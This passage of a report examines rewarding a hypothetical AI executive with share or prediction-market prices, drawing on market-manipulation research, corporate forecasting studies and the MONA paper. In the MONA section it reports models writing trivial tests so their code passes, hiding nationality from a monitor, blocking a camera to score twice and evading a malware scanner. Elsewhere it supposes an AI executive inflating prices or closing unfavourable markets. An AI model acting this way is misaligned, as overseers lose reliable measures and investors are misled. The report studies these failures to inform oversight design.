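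Training would reinforce the first of these effects, because the price and the reward would rise whenever the AI executive's side bought more than traders expected. If traders came to expect the buying, it would no longer raise the price on average, but the price would fall if the executive stopped. Stein's manager, who raises current profits by borrowing from future ones, is in the same position.

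### Whether the argument applies to an AI executive

In Hanson and Oprea's model, traders don't know exactly what the manipulator wants, but they have to be right about it on average. An overseer could help traders with this by publishing the AI executive's reward formula. If copies of the same system ran many companies, traders would also have a lot of evidence about its habits. But that evidence might become unreliable each time the developer released a new version, and traders could be wrong in the same direction at every company until they learned the new version's habits.

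Traders also need enough money to bet against the manipulator. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit. Rasooly and Rozzi assume that traders dislike risk, and in their simulations the price never fully recovers, even with 61 traders. A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that people with a stake in a large policy decision may have far more to gain than the market's traders have to bet. Hanson replied that speculators together have far more money than such an interest group.

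He is probably right about the shares of a large company, which professional investors already trade every day. A contract on one project that pays in ten years is a harder case, because traders who could correct its price may have better uses for their money in the meantime. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a price change of a given size might even last longer in a very valuable market, because it costs more to reverse and an expensive trade looks better informed. They haven't tested this, and such markets usually have more traders to correct the price.

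Trading losses also deter only those who bear them. If an AI executive lost $1 million of the company's money trading the project contract, the loss would come to a fifth of a cent for each of the company's 500 million shares. It would hardly affect a reward based on the share price, and it wouldn't count at all in a reward based on the contract price. In theory, those losses pay other traders to do research, so the company's owners would be funding the market's accuracy without having agreed to it.

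That subsidy depends on the manipulator losing money to people who have done their research, and an AI executive may not lose, because it knows more about the project than any outsider. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with real information could prove that they weren't a manipulator, and in Hanson's model the insider has no way to do so. Traders who see the executive's side buying can't tell whether it is manipulating the price or trading on inside knowledge, so they can only respond to the average of the two. When the purchase reflects inside knowledge, the people who sell lose money, which makes research less attractive.

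More research may not help much if the AI executive controls the evidence. Each of the two traders in the example paid $150,000 to learn the contract's value, but they would mostly be studying reports that the AI executive had written. The AI executive might also influence the outcome, as Coinbase's chief executive did by reading out a list of words. Anyone who had correctly judged the original price to be too high would then lose the bet.

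So the theory is most convincing for outsiders who want to mislead an overseer, such as a competitor or an investor who has bet against the company. For the AI executive itself, it is safest to assume that other traders won't correct everything it does. Trading is easier to control than announcements. The executive has to communicate with investors to do its job, but it doesn't have to trade in the contract that sets its reward, so developers can ban it from doing so and record every payment it makes. The ban wouldn't stop shareholders or suppliers who also want a higher price, or prevent the executive from persuading others to trade. Rasooly and Rozzi mention that comments on a market might also move its price, but they didn't test this.

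### Trading agents that learn to move a benchmark

Computer simulations can show whether a trading system discovers manipulation by itself. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman studied this in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*. A benchmark is a figure calculated from market prices and used to determine payouts on other contracts. In their simulated market, one trader learned to trade by reinforcement learning while also holding contracts outside the market whose value depended on the benchmark. It accepted worse results in the market because it gained more from those contracts.

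An AI executive rewarded on a market price would be in a similar position even if it held no contracts, because its reward would take the place of the outside holdings. However, the simulation can't show how well a real market would resist manipulation, because the other traders followed simple rules and didn't investigate the manipulator. The correction that Hanson and Oprea describe therefore had little chance to occur.

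Human traders don't necessarily make that correction either. Deck and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Veiga and Vorsatz in which a robot with no information traded in a fixed pattern, whether or not it was profitable. The robot raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some of the human traders knew that value, although it had no significant effect on the final price. It also made money on average, while both informed and uninformed human traders lost money. Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on manipulators losing money to other traders.

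## Prediction markets compared with human judges, and over long horizons

Few organisations have tested whether a market judges decisions better than a panel of experts does. The most direct comparison so far involved grants to cryptocurrency projects.

### A market and a council choose the same grants

Optimism is the organisation behind a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain. In spring 2025, a decision market and Optimism's usual panel of experts, the Grants Council, each chose five projects from the same list of 22. Each chosen project received 100,000 OP, Optimism's token. Optimism wanted to know which method would find the projects whose deposits on the Superchain grew most.

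Forecasters estimated how much each project's deposits would grow between March 20 and June 12 if it received a grant. They traded with play tokens, so they risked no money, but the best of them won OP. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

Deposits in the market's top five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's top five. But Rocket Pool and SuperForm were on both lists, so the difference comes from the other three projects on each list, and mostly from one, Balancer & Beets. The council had ranked it sixth, and one more point would have tied it for fifth. The market's list included the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst. Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well as the council, but with so few projects the result could easily be luck.

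Butter, the company that ran the market, claims a much larger gain. *InfoFi Domain*, a funding proposal by its chief executive McKenzie-Landell (2025), reports a "219x improvement", from $0.28 of growth per OP under the council to $61.50 under the market. The ratio is so large because the council's figure is close to zero. If the council's projects had grown by $0.01 per OP, the same market result would have given a ratio of more than 6,000.

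The market also greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow. Its forecasts for the five winners add up to $239.2 million, almost eight times the actual growth, which a forum member who commented on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* put at about $31 million. Butter's figure of $61.50 for each of 500,000 OP supports this estimate, since it gives a total of $30.75 million. Optimism also says the forecasts were about $200 million too high.

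Rocket Pool accounts for $59 million of the error. It had the market's highest forecast, but its deposits on the Superchain stayed at zero. Optimism thinks people confused wider use of Rocket Pool's token with deposits in Rocket Pool itself, when only the deposits counted. The experts ranked Rocket Pool second, so they may have made the same mistake.

Play money probably explains much of the rest, because nobody lost real money on an inflated forecast. The starting price may also have mattered, since every market opened at $50 million and the ten highest forecasts all ended between $37 million and $59 million. The fifth-place project, which earned a grant, beat the sixth by about $36,000 of forecast growth. In the comments on *Experimenting with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions*, one trader who had started with 100 play tokens said they hesitated to sell because the sale would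 have changed the top five. Another participant warned that teams could easily coordinate to support their own projects.

A market can still rank projects correctly when all its forecasts are too high, so these errors matter less to an overseer who only wants to pick the best five. But if the forecast is the reward, an AI executive would pay the true cost of each project and be rewarded for eight times the benefit, so it would learn to approve projects that lose money.

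Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* later compared the five projects the market funded with the other 17 to test whether the grants had caused any growth. The grants seemed to help at first, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. The market may simply have picked projects that were already doing well. Forecasters were asked only how much each project would grow with a grant, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown which projects needed the money. This problem is separate from selection bias in conditional prices.

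It is also unclear how hard the council tried. The forum member, who seems to have sat on the council, wrote that it received little more than a list of names and that some of its voting slots stayed blank. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. The commenter suggested comparing the market with a random choice instead, which would at least show whether the prices contained any information.

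In July 2025, the Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on a cryptocurrency exchange, ran a smaller market and asked traders a better question. They priced the future deposits of four lending services both with and without a $100,000 grant (Geer, 2025, *Case Study*). The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest difference between the two prices. Over five days, 29 people traded about $70,000. Morpho's deposits went on to average $207 million, 11.8% above the forecast.

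That is much closer than Optimism's forecasts, but a total is easier to predict than growth because part of the total already exists when trading starts. The choice also depended on what Morpho's deposits would have been without the grant, which nobody can observe. No panel judged the same four applicants. Geer adds that insiders influenced the market more than the organisers had expected.

### Markets inside companies

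Companies have much longer records of markets in which their own employees forecast sales, deadlines and outside events. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied 1,764 of these markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company not named in the version published in 2015. In all four of their comparisons with a human forecaster, the market had a lower average squared error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses.

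| Company and subject | Source of the human forecast | Market's squared error compared with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales of six models | Official expert forecast | 26% lower |
| Google, demand for its products | Ranges chosen by a product manager | 27% lower |
| Materials company, economic figures | Ranges chosen by an expert | 8% lower |
| Materials company, economic figures | Single threshold chosen by an expert | 9% lower |

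Only Ford's experts made formal forecasts. At the other two companies, organisers asked someone knowledgeable to divide the possible outcomes into equally likely ranges, or to pick a threshold with an even chance of being exceeded. Cowgill and Zitzewitz used the middle of those ranges, or the threshold, as that person's forecast. The people who set these ranges and thresholds may have put in less effort than Ford's experts did. The traders could also see the ranges, so they had the expert's opinion as well as their own knowledge.

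Ford's comparison is the fairest, because the company kept its official forecasts from nearly all the traders, but it is also the least certain. It covers 78 forecasts over 13 weeks, and if the market and the experts were equally good, a difference this large would turn up about one time in ten. The 26% reduction in squared error means that a typical miss was only about 14% smaller.

The experts' forecasts still contained information that the market's didn't. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that the combination of the two forecasts that best predicted Ford's sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38. A company that replaced its experts with the market would have lost some accuracy compared with using both.

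These markets needed little money or trading. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, or $25 to $100 for each active trader. The materials company offered no money, and its 57 traders made an average of nine trades per market, yet its prices showed almost no consistent bias. But those markets covered outside events that the traders didn't control, and for some figures, such as the oil price, traders could copy a public futures price.

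Google's markets were less reliable on subjects that resemble an AI executive's projects. Contracts that paid $1 if a project finished on time were overpriced by about 24 cents, after adjusting for how far the price was from even odds. Employees showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were slightly pessimistic about outside news. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success, perhaps to impress their managers or perhaps because they believed it would succeed.

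Mood also seems to have affected contract prices. The day after Google's shares rose by 2%, contracts on outcomes good for the company cost 3 to 4 cents more than usual. An overseer who used both the share price and a contract traded by employees might therefore count the same optimism twice.

The optimism faded over about two and a half years, as experienced traders bet against it and unsuccessful ones left. That is encouraging for markets that settle every quarter, but traders who had to wait ten years to learn that they had been too optimistic couldn't improve in the same way.

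A market can also reveal bad news that employees wouldn't tell their bosses. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and employees had bet heavily against success. After one of Google's leaders joked about the bets at a company meeting, managers changed the plan and filled the job that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it had forecast trouble with a project. They suggest that executives who expect to perform poorly may prefer a vague measure of their performance. An AI executive rewarded on such a market might also find reasons to close it, so the overseer would have to control whether it stays open. Listed companies also have a legal reason to be cautious. Google decided against markets on advertising revenue and other goals that mattered most to its share price, because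 the forecasts could have become inside information.

### How a long wait distorts a price

Markets on sales forecasts settle in weeks and Google's markets on its goals settled in a quarter, but the AI executive's project pays off in year 10. Researchers often test prediction markets by checking whether events priced at 60 cents happen 60% of the time. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, calls their conclusions "broadly positive but mixed". They are mixed partly because prices become less reliable when settlement is far away.

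Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and a trader thinks it is worth $0.60. If it settles tomorrow, the trader expects to make 20% in a day. If it settles in five years, the expected profit is still 20%, but that is only 3.7% a year. A bond paying 4% would earn more with much less risk, so the trader buys the bond and leaves the contract's price at $0.50, even though they think it is too low.

Antweiler, in *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012), worked out that this opportunity cost reduces trading and also pushes prices towards 50 cents. Prices shift because the two sides of a bet tie up different amounts of money. At a price of 20 cents, the buyer puts up 20 cents and the seller puts up 80. A buyer who thinks the contract is worth 22 cents expects a return of 10%. A seller who thinks it is worth 18 cents expects only 2.5%, so sellers drop out sooner and the price rises. Above 50 cents, buyers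 put up more than sellers, so the price falls.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derived the range of opinions that a price leaves out. Let p be the price and q a trader's own estimate of the chance. Let β be the amount that a trader would need to receive at settlement to make it worth giving up $1 today. Someone who cares only about expected profit follows these rules:

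buy if q > βp

sell if 1 − q > β(1 − p)

For a trader who can earn 8% a year elsewhere, β is 1.47 over five years. At a price of 50 cents, such traders will buy only if they put the chance above 73%, and sell only if they put it below 27%. Those with estimates in between stay out, even if they are well informed.

Over ten years β is 2.16, and no price is acceptable to both a buyer and a seller. Between them they put up $1, and one of them receives $1 in year 10, which is worth 46 cents today. If a trader were willing to pay 28 cents for a contract on the ten-year project, a seller would have to put up the other 72 cents for a payment worth at most 46 cents, so the trade wouldn't happen. Some people might still trade in the hope of selling before settlement, but they would be betting on the next buyer's opinion.

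Page and Clemen tested their theory on 1,787 markets from the exchange Intrade, with more than 500,000 trades. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time, so prices were biased toward 50 cents. The bias was stronger when settlement was more than 100 days away. It was strongest for politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. None of these markets lasted two years.

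A bias towards 50 cents would make the reward too small but leave its sign correct. If a project's chance of success rose from 15.3% to 87.4%, the price would rise from 20 to 80 cents, so the AI executive would earn 60 cents for an improvement worth 72 cents. The shortfall grows with the time until a contract settles, so the AI executive would earn less for improving a distant project than for an equal improvement to one that settles soon. Training would then favour short-term projects, which the market price was supposed to prevent. An overseer could correct for the bias, but would need to estimate it from contracts that had taken just as long to settle.

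The people who do trade may be a worse problem. Under Page and Clemen's rules, nobody looking for a profit should trade long contracts at prices close to zero or $1, but people on Intrade did. The study suggests some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price. Most careful traders could leave a ten-year contract on an AI executive's project, while traders who benefit from a high price stay.

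More trading might help, though the evidence conflicts. Page and Clemen found no significant link between trading volume and this bias. Asterisk (2026) looked at thousands of potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher volume went with better accuracy, but only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. The article also concludes that neither company has shown its prices to be more accurate than other forecasting methods, though its author runs a firm that sells competing AI forecasts. The typical useful market attracted about $42,000 of trading, far too little to pay for a $5 million assessment of one project.

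### Paying interest on bets

If the problem is that a bet earns nothing while the trader waits, the operator could pay interest on it. Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. It will take years to learn from their prices whether this helps with long contracts, so Maresca tested the idea on simulated traders in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

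Each simulated market had ten traders, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%, which the traders didn't know. Each trader saw the results of 200 random draws with that probability, then traded for ten rounds. Traders could put any leftover money into a safe investment paying 4% a year or a risky one expected to return 10%. The contracts settled after either four days or two years, and either paid 4% annual interest or paid none. Maresca ran each of these four combinations 100 times.

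| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Gap between best bid and best offer | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error. Interest removed about 83% of that increase, but the standard error is wide enough that the true share could be anything from a small part to all of it. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation. Traders kept most of their money out of the two-year market when it paid no interest, and put in more than three times as much when it did. The extra money could also make the price harder to manipulate, since the effects of manipulation in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment tended to last longest in quiet markets.

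A loss of 0.72 points is surprisingly small. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicted about 6 points, and Maresca puts the bias in the Intrade data at 4.7 to 10.9 points for contracts more than 100 days from settlement. Maresca argues that the earlier figures may include the effects of real uncertainty about distant events. In the simulation, traders had the same information whether they had to wait four days or two years, so only the wait could cause a difference.

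Simulated traders are useful for this kind of test because the researcher knows the true probability and can change one condition at a time. Such tests can show that a rule works on traders who understand it and respond sensibly, but not how large the effect would be among people, who may be more impatient, enjoy gambling or forget a bet they made two years ago. Simulated traders that all run on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

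Some design choices probably made the long wait look less harmful. Maresca left out cautious traders after a pilot showed that they rarely bought contracts, but real markets would lose those traders too. The remaining traders received accurate information for free. On a real ten-year project, someone has to pay for the research, and a long wait makes that harder to justify. Nobody in the simulation was trying to mislead the traders, either.

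If the simulation's ten traders had honestly reported their draws, an organiser could have pooled all 2,000 and estimated the probability with an average error of about 0.4 points, while even the four-day market was off by 2.0. A survey can therefore beat a market when people have no reason to lie and their information is easy to combine. An overseer can't count on either condition when the AI executive's own staff hold the information.

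The interest paid on traders' money also has to match what they could earn elsewhere. Intrade paid a bank's rate on balances above $20,000, but its long-term contracts were still biased. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% on each short-term bet can earn over 10% from five in a row, so the best traders give up the most by tying up money in a long-term contract. For a trader who wants 8% a year, a ten-year contract with 4% interest is about as unattractive as a five-year contract with none.

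Antweiler proposed that the operator invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each trader's risk tolerance. Someone who would otherwise have held shares could then earn the return on shares while waiting for the contract to settle. This needn't cost the overseer much, because the return comes from the traders' own money. The arrangement removes the cost of waiting but doesn't pay anyone to study the project, so a contract that few people would otherwise trade would still need a subsidy.

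### Where a market would help an overseer

Markets have a modestly better record than experts at predicting figures that many employees know something about and that arrive within a few months, such as sales. Ford's data suggest using both. The evidence for markets is strongest for these figures, but an overseer hardly needs a market price for them, because the real results arrive soon enough to train an AI executive on them directly.

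Neither method is clearly better for choosing between projects. Optimism suggests keeping councils for decisions that need a lot of background knowledge or close work with applicants, and many of an AI executive's large projects would fit that description. A board can ask for a cheaper factory or a smaller first stage, whereas traders can only price the plan as proposed. A market is more useful when the people who know about a problem are junior or afraid to speak, provided they can trade without their managers finding out.

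Nobody has compared markets with experts on decisions whose results take ten years to appear. Experts on a panel don't tie up their own money, so the wait doesn't drive them away, but they may have left the company long before anyone learns whether they were right. A ten-year contract that pays no interest would probably attract few serious traders. Conditional markets in the company's own shares avoid most of this problem. They tie up money only until the decision, when traders get either a refund or an ordinary share, which should earn a return for as long as they hold it. But a single project barely moves the price of a large company's shares.

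An overseer could also use contracts on earlier milestones. A drug that will earn most of its profit in year 10 might have trial results in year 2, and traders could price contracts on those results. There is at least some evidence about how accurate markets are over that shorter period. Experts would then estimate how much a successful trial is worth. The overseer would have to choose the milestones, because an AI executive rewarded on them would otherwise prefer projects with early tests that are easy to pass.

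## Experiments with AI agents and AI forecasters

An AI executive that preferred projects with easy early tests would be doing on a larger scale what a language model learned to do in an experiment at Google DeepMind. For each programming problem, the model wrote ten tests and then the code, earning a small reward for correct tests and a larger one for code that passed them. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned any list unchanged.

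*MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") describes this experiment and a training method that prevented the cheating. The method rewards an agent now for results expected later, as a share price would.

### Training one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a in situation s that maximises:

r(s, a) + expected value of (γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the next two steps, and γ is the discount factor. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an estimate in their place:

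r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The immediate reward is r_I. The approval reward, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much an action improves the agent's future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without checking what the action leads to. Training optimizes only one step ahead, so any foresight has to come from the overseer.

In the programming task, easy tests still make the second step easier, but training with MONA no longer rewards the model for that when it writes the tests. The researchers call cheating of this kind, such as writing easy tests to make the second step easier, multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that would not earn the high reward separately. They prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to influence its current rewards, including the approval, but none to influence later situations or rewards.

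For an AI executive, r_I could be the dividend and r_A the share price just after a decision. The price before the decision is the same whatever the executive does, so this amounts to rewarding the price change over a very short horizon.

If the approval equals the true value of each situation under the best possible decisions, MONA finds the best policy, which is the same guarantee an accurate price gives. A less demanding condition is that the approval equals the value of letting a certain expert take over after the action. The trained agent then does at least as well as that expert. So if traders correctly priced each decision on the assumption that a competent human team would run the company afterwards, the AI executive would do at least as well as that team. Both guarantees require exact values, which no market provides.

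### Three test settings

In the programming task, the researchers gave both methods the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier steps. They trained ten models with each method. Ordinary training did better on the tests the models had written, while MONA did better on a separate set of good, held-out tests. The models trained with MONA also tried trivial tests during training, but training didn't reinforce this.

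The second task was to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances gave the right answer 70% of the time and nationality gave it every time. Models trained in the ordinary way scored higher than they could have without using nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised them. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, those models did much worse. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as the finances allowed, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

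The third was a game called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score twice. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training, but not under one-step training with accurate approval. In another test, an agent that already blocked the camera every time stopped doing so when trained with MONA.

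Other runs used horizons between one step and the whole game. Longer horizons led to more cheating, but when the approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. In versions where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning to cheat. An overseer might give an AI executive a two-year horizon so that temporary hype is no longer rewarded. The overseer is then assuming that any serious fraud takes longer than two years to set up and profit from, but nobody knows in advance how long the easiest fraud takes.

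These experiments were small and designed to make cheating easy to see. The language-model tasks had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is far weaker than current systems. MONA also does not address cheating within a single step. For example, some models passed their own tests by writing a special case for each one, which the researchers discouraged by penalising long code.

### Six ways to produce approval

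The overseer must not base the approval on what happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, let it make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality, so the cheating returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead.

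The researchers list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves an action if it would help them.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team.
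4. The overseer finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or in the real world, and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the overseer calculates the same reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

They used the second method in their main experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. A board that scored an AI executive's proposals would also be using it.

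A market price could fit more than one method on this list. Conditional markets that close before the decision fit the third method, because nothing has happened yet. A share price three months after the decision also reflects the first results, including any that the AI executive has arranged, so it partly fits the sixth. In the discussion of the blog post about *MONA*, one of the researchers said that the overseer of an agent that uses a computer should probably see the immediate effect of each action, because this seemed safe and would prevent silly mistakes. However, the immediate effect of a company announcement is a change in traders' beliefs, which the AI executive may be manipulating.

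Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the game's exact approval with approval from a learned model. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and how likely it was to lead to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates was the reward.

| Training method | Games with cheating | Games completed as intended |
|---|---|---|
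| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original researchers' published data. The last row mostly reflects an agent that hadn't learned to play. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Most of the tests were also single runs. The classifiers had to be trained on examples of cheating, but MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't recognise cheating. So the result doesn't yet show whether a learned judge can be both safe and useful.

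### What traders might approve

The researchers warn that the third method could mislead the overseer. In the loan task, traders might notice that a summary revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward, without mentioning that it would come from behaviour nobody wanted. The overseer would see only the high price and approve the summary.

A contract on an AI executive's project could fail in the same way. Suppose the contract on whether the project will meet its ten-year profit target trades at 60 cents, and the AI executive proposes letting the project's manager decide which sales count towards the target. Traders see that the target has become easier to reach and bid the price up to 80 cents. Their forecast is right, but the overseer rewards the AI executive for a 20-cent rise that came from weakening the measurement.

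Share prices discourage fraud somewhat, because fraud can lead to fines, but they reflect only the expected cost. Suppose an illegal scheme would add $300 million to the company's value and has a 10% chance of leading to a $1 billion penalty. Traders who knew this would value the scheme at $200 million, or 40 cents a share, which is more than twice the reward for the good $100 million project.

In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, discussed this problem with Lindner, one of the MONA researchers. The example is an AI system that sets up a corporate structure that is forecast to be very profitable, for reasons the forecast doesn't reveal. Filan suggested that the danger comes from a judge who foresees the profit but not how the company will make it. A judge who doesn't foresee the profit won't reward the structure, and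 neither will a judge who sees that the profit is improper.

Lindner thought a person was unlikely to be in that zone but agreed that a prediction market could be. A market might still work if all the traders thought like the overseer and missed the improper route, but it could fail if some noticed it. Better-informed traders, who make prices more accurate, can therefore make this problem worse.

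A reader of the blog post raised a related objection, that people often can't interpret a market. MONA is supposed to produce plans that humans understand, but a price comes without reasons, and perhaps no single trader understands the whole plan. The reply conceded that with a prediction market, one can no longer accurately claim that individual humans understand the agent's strategy.

An overseer could require both a higher price and an explanation that the board accepts. This would block the change to the project's accounting if anyone on the board understood it. It would also block good ideas that the board couldn't follow, and a price was attractive partly because it might reward such ideas. MONA has the same drawback. The example in the MONA paper is a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts at first took for a mistake.

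The loss may be smaller than that example suggests. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that the move puzzled strong players but they didn't dismiss it, and that many other surprising moves make sense after looking about ten moves ahead. Lindner added that he often recognises good research proposals he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan proposed training a Go program on a good amateur's judgments to see how far it could surpass the amateur. The result would be useful for an AI executive too, since the traders judging its decisions may understand the business less well than it does.

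### Single actions that lift the price

One-step training would remove an AI executive's reward for some long, hidden plans. Suppose the executive could spend three years moving the company's accounting under its own control and then inflate the profit in the fourth. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon would reinforce the preparations because they lead to the later reward. One-step training would reinforce them only if they raised the price at the time. But traders who foresaw the fraud might raise the price if they expected to sell before others discovered it.

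One-step training would create the strongest incentive to exaggerate, because the misleading $5 announcement would earn its full $5. It would also reward well-timed good news and hidden spending cuts, as long as each one raised the price on its own.

The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. But larger steps are easier to judge from a share price, because the effect of a small decision is lost in the price's ordinary movement. Dividing the good 17-cent project into 50 steps would leave each one worth about a third of a cent. A large acquisition has a more visible effect on the price, but it gives the AI executive thousands of details in which to hide something. Conditional markets reduce the noise, but they don't remove this conflict, because somebody still has to be paid to study each step.

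MONA could be more useful for keeping compliance checks reliable. The MONA paper describes a hypothetical agent that earns money through a computer and discovers it can profit by sending malicious software. A scanner would probably catch the software at first. But if ordinary training penalised the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, the agent could learn to evade the scanner and keep the profit. Under MONA's one-step training, disguising the software is rewarded only if the disguise itself looks useful to the overseer. Developers of an AI executive could apply the same principle to audits by not letting later profits reinforce the actions that got a decision past the auditor.

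The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also don't guarantee that a one-step agent won't cheat over many steps, since it might do so by luck or because it has long-term goals from outside this training.

### AI forecasters in place of traders

An overseer who can't attract traders could ask an AI system for the forecast. Nobody would then need to tie up money for ten years or recover the cost of their research. FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, published in September 2026, tested this approach on Hanson's question of whether a company would be worth more without its chief executive.

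The forecasts covered eight American companies. Under "retain", the board keeps the chief executive for now. Under "replace", it decides now to remove the executive within three months and looks for a successor in the meantime. For each choice, the AI system forecast earnings per share over the last four quarters reported by August 31, 2029, and the share price on that date with dividends reinvested. The table gives the middle forecasts.

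| Company | Earnings: retain | Earnings: replace | Share price: retain | Share price: replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $7.13 | $5.93 | $271 | $248 |
| Intuit | $24.83 | $23.00 | $431 | $418 |
| Adobe | $23.33 | $22.53 | $316 | $307 |
| Bank of America | $6.08 | $5.89 | $84 | $82 |
| 3M | $9.50 | $8.63 | $220 | $197 |
| Disney | $7.48 | $6.98 | $135 | $128 |
| Tesla | $2.35 | $2.33 | $430 | $320 |
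| UnitedHealth | $24.37 | $22.83 | $528 | $501 |

Replacing Elon Musk at Tesla barely changed the earnings forecast but lowered the share price forecast by about a quarter. According to FutureSearch, a professional successor would cut spending, and Musk would forfeit his share award, which would also reduce costs. But Tesla would lose its chance of very large profits from self-driving vehicles, and investors pay a high price for each dollar of its earnings because they believe in Musk.

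Neither measure is clearly right for an AI executive. Earnings in 2029 leave out everything the company might earn later, which is the problem the share price was supposed to solve. The share price reflects those later profits, but it also reflects how investors feel about the person in charge. An AI executive rewarded on a forecast of the share price would gain from winning a following among investors, even if this did nothing for the company's profit.

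One forecasting run for all eight companies took about 20 minutes and cost about $30. At that rate, forecasts for the Fortune 500 would cost about $1,900, compared with the $1 million that Hanson guessed it would take to start his markets.

FutureSearch sells forecasts like these, and nobody will know the outcomes until 2029. Even then, each company will have either kept or replaced its chief executive, so nobody will see the result of the other choice. The gap between the two forecasts, on which an overseer would base the reward, can therefore never be checked for a single company.

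FutureSearch ran the earnings forecasts twice, and for seven of the eight companies the gap between the "retain" and "replace" forecasts changed by less than 30 cents. FutureSearch treats this stability as a reason for trust, but a forecaster with a consistent bias would be just as stable. FutureSearch also asked for ordinary earnings forecasts that didn't mention a decision. For Intuit, Adobe and Tesla, these differed from the "retain" forecast by more than the "replace" forecast did, and for Boeing by the same amount. Some of that difference is noise, which a joint forecast of both choices should partly cancel, but it is large compared with the effect the overseer wants to measure.

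The noise matters even more for small decisions. For Adobe, Disney and UnitedHealth, the gap changed by roughly 1% of earnings between runs, while the good $100 million project adds only 0.17% to its company's value. If each run had a random error of 1%, it would take about (2 × 1/0.17)² ≈ 140 runs to distinguish an effect of that size from the noise. At just under $4 per company for each run, those runs would cost a little over $500, which is far less than a market would need. Averaging them would reduce the random error but not any bias. The overseer could also ask about the project's own profit instead of the whole company's.

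FutureSearch designed its forecasts to estimate the effect of the decision itself, which would avoid the selection bias in conditional markets. The company lists conditions for this: the decision-maker fully controls the choice, supplies the relevant background, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A board replacing a human executive meets only some of these conditions, because it can change its mind at the next meeting and can't force a good successor to accept the job. An overseer replacing one AI executive with another has more control, because the replacement is available and can't refuse.

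The AI forecaster could still treat a replacement as a sign of trouble, as traders would. It forecast lower earnings and share prices under "replace" for all eight companies, which that bias would also produce. The forecasts also depend on the alternative being considered. FutureSearch had earlier forecast that several of the companies would gain from appointing a named, willing successor within weeks. An overseer should therefore compare an AI executive with a specific replacement.

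### How good the forecasters are

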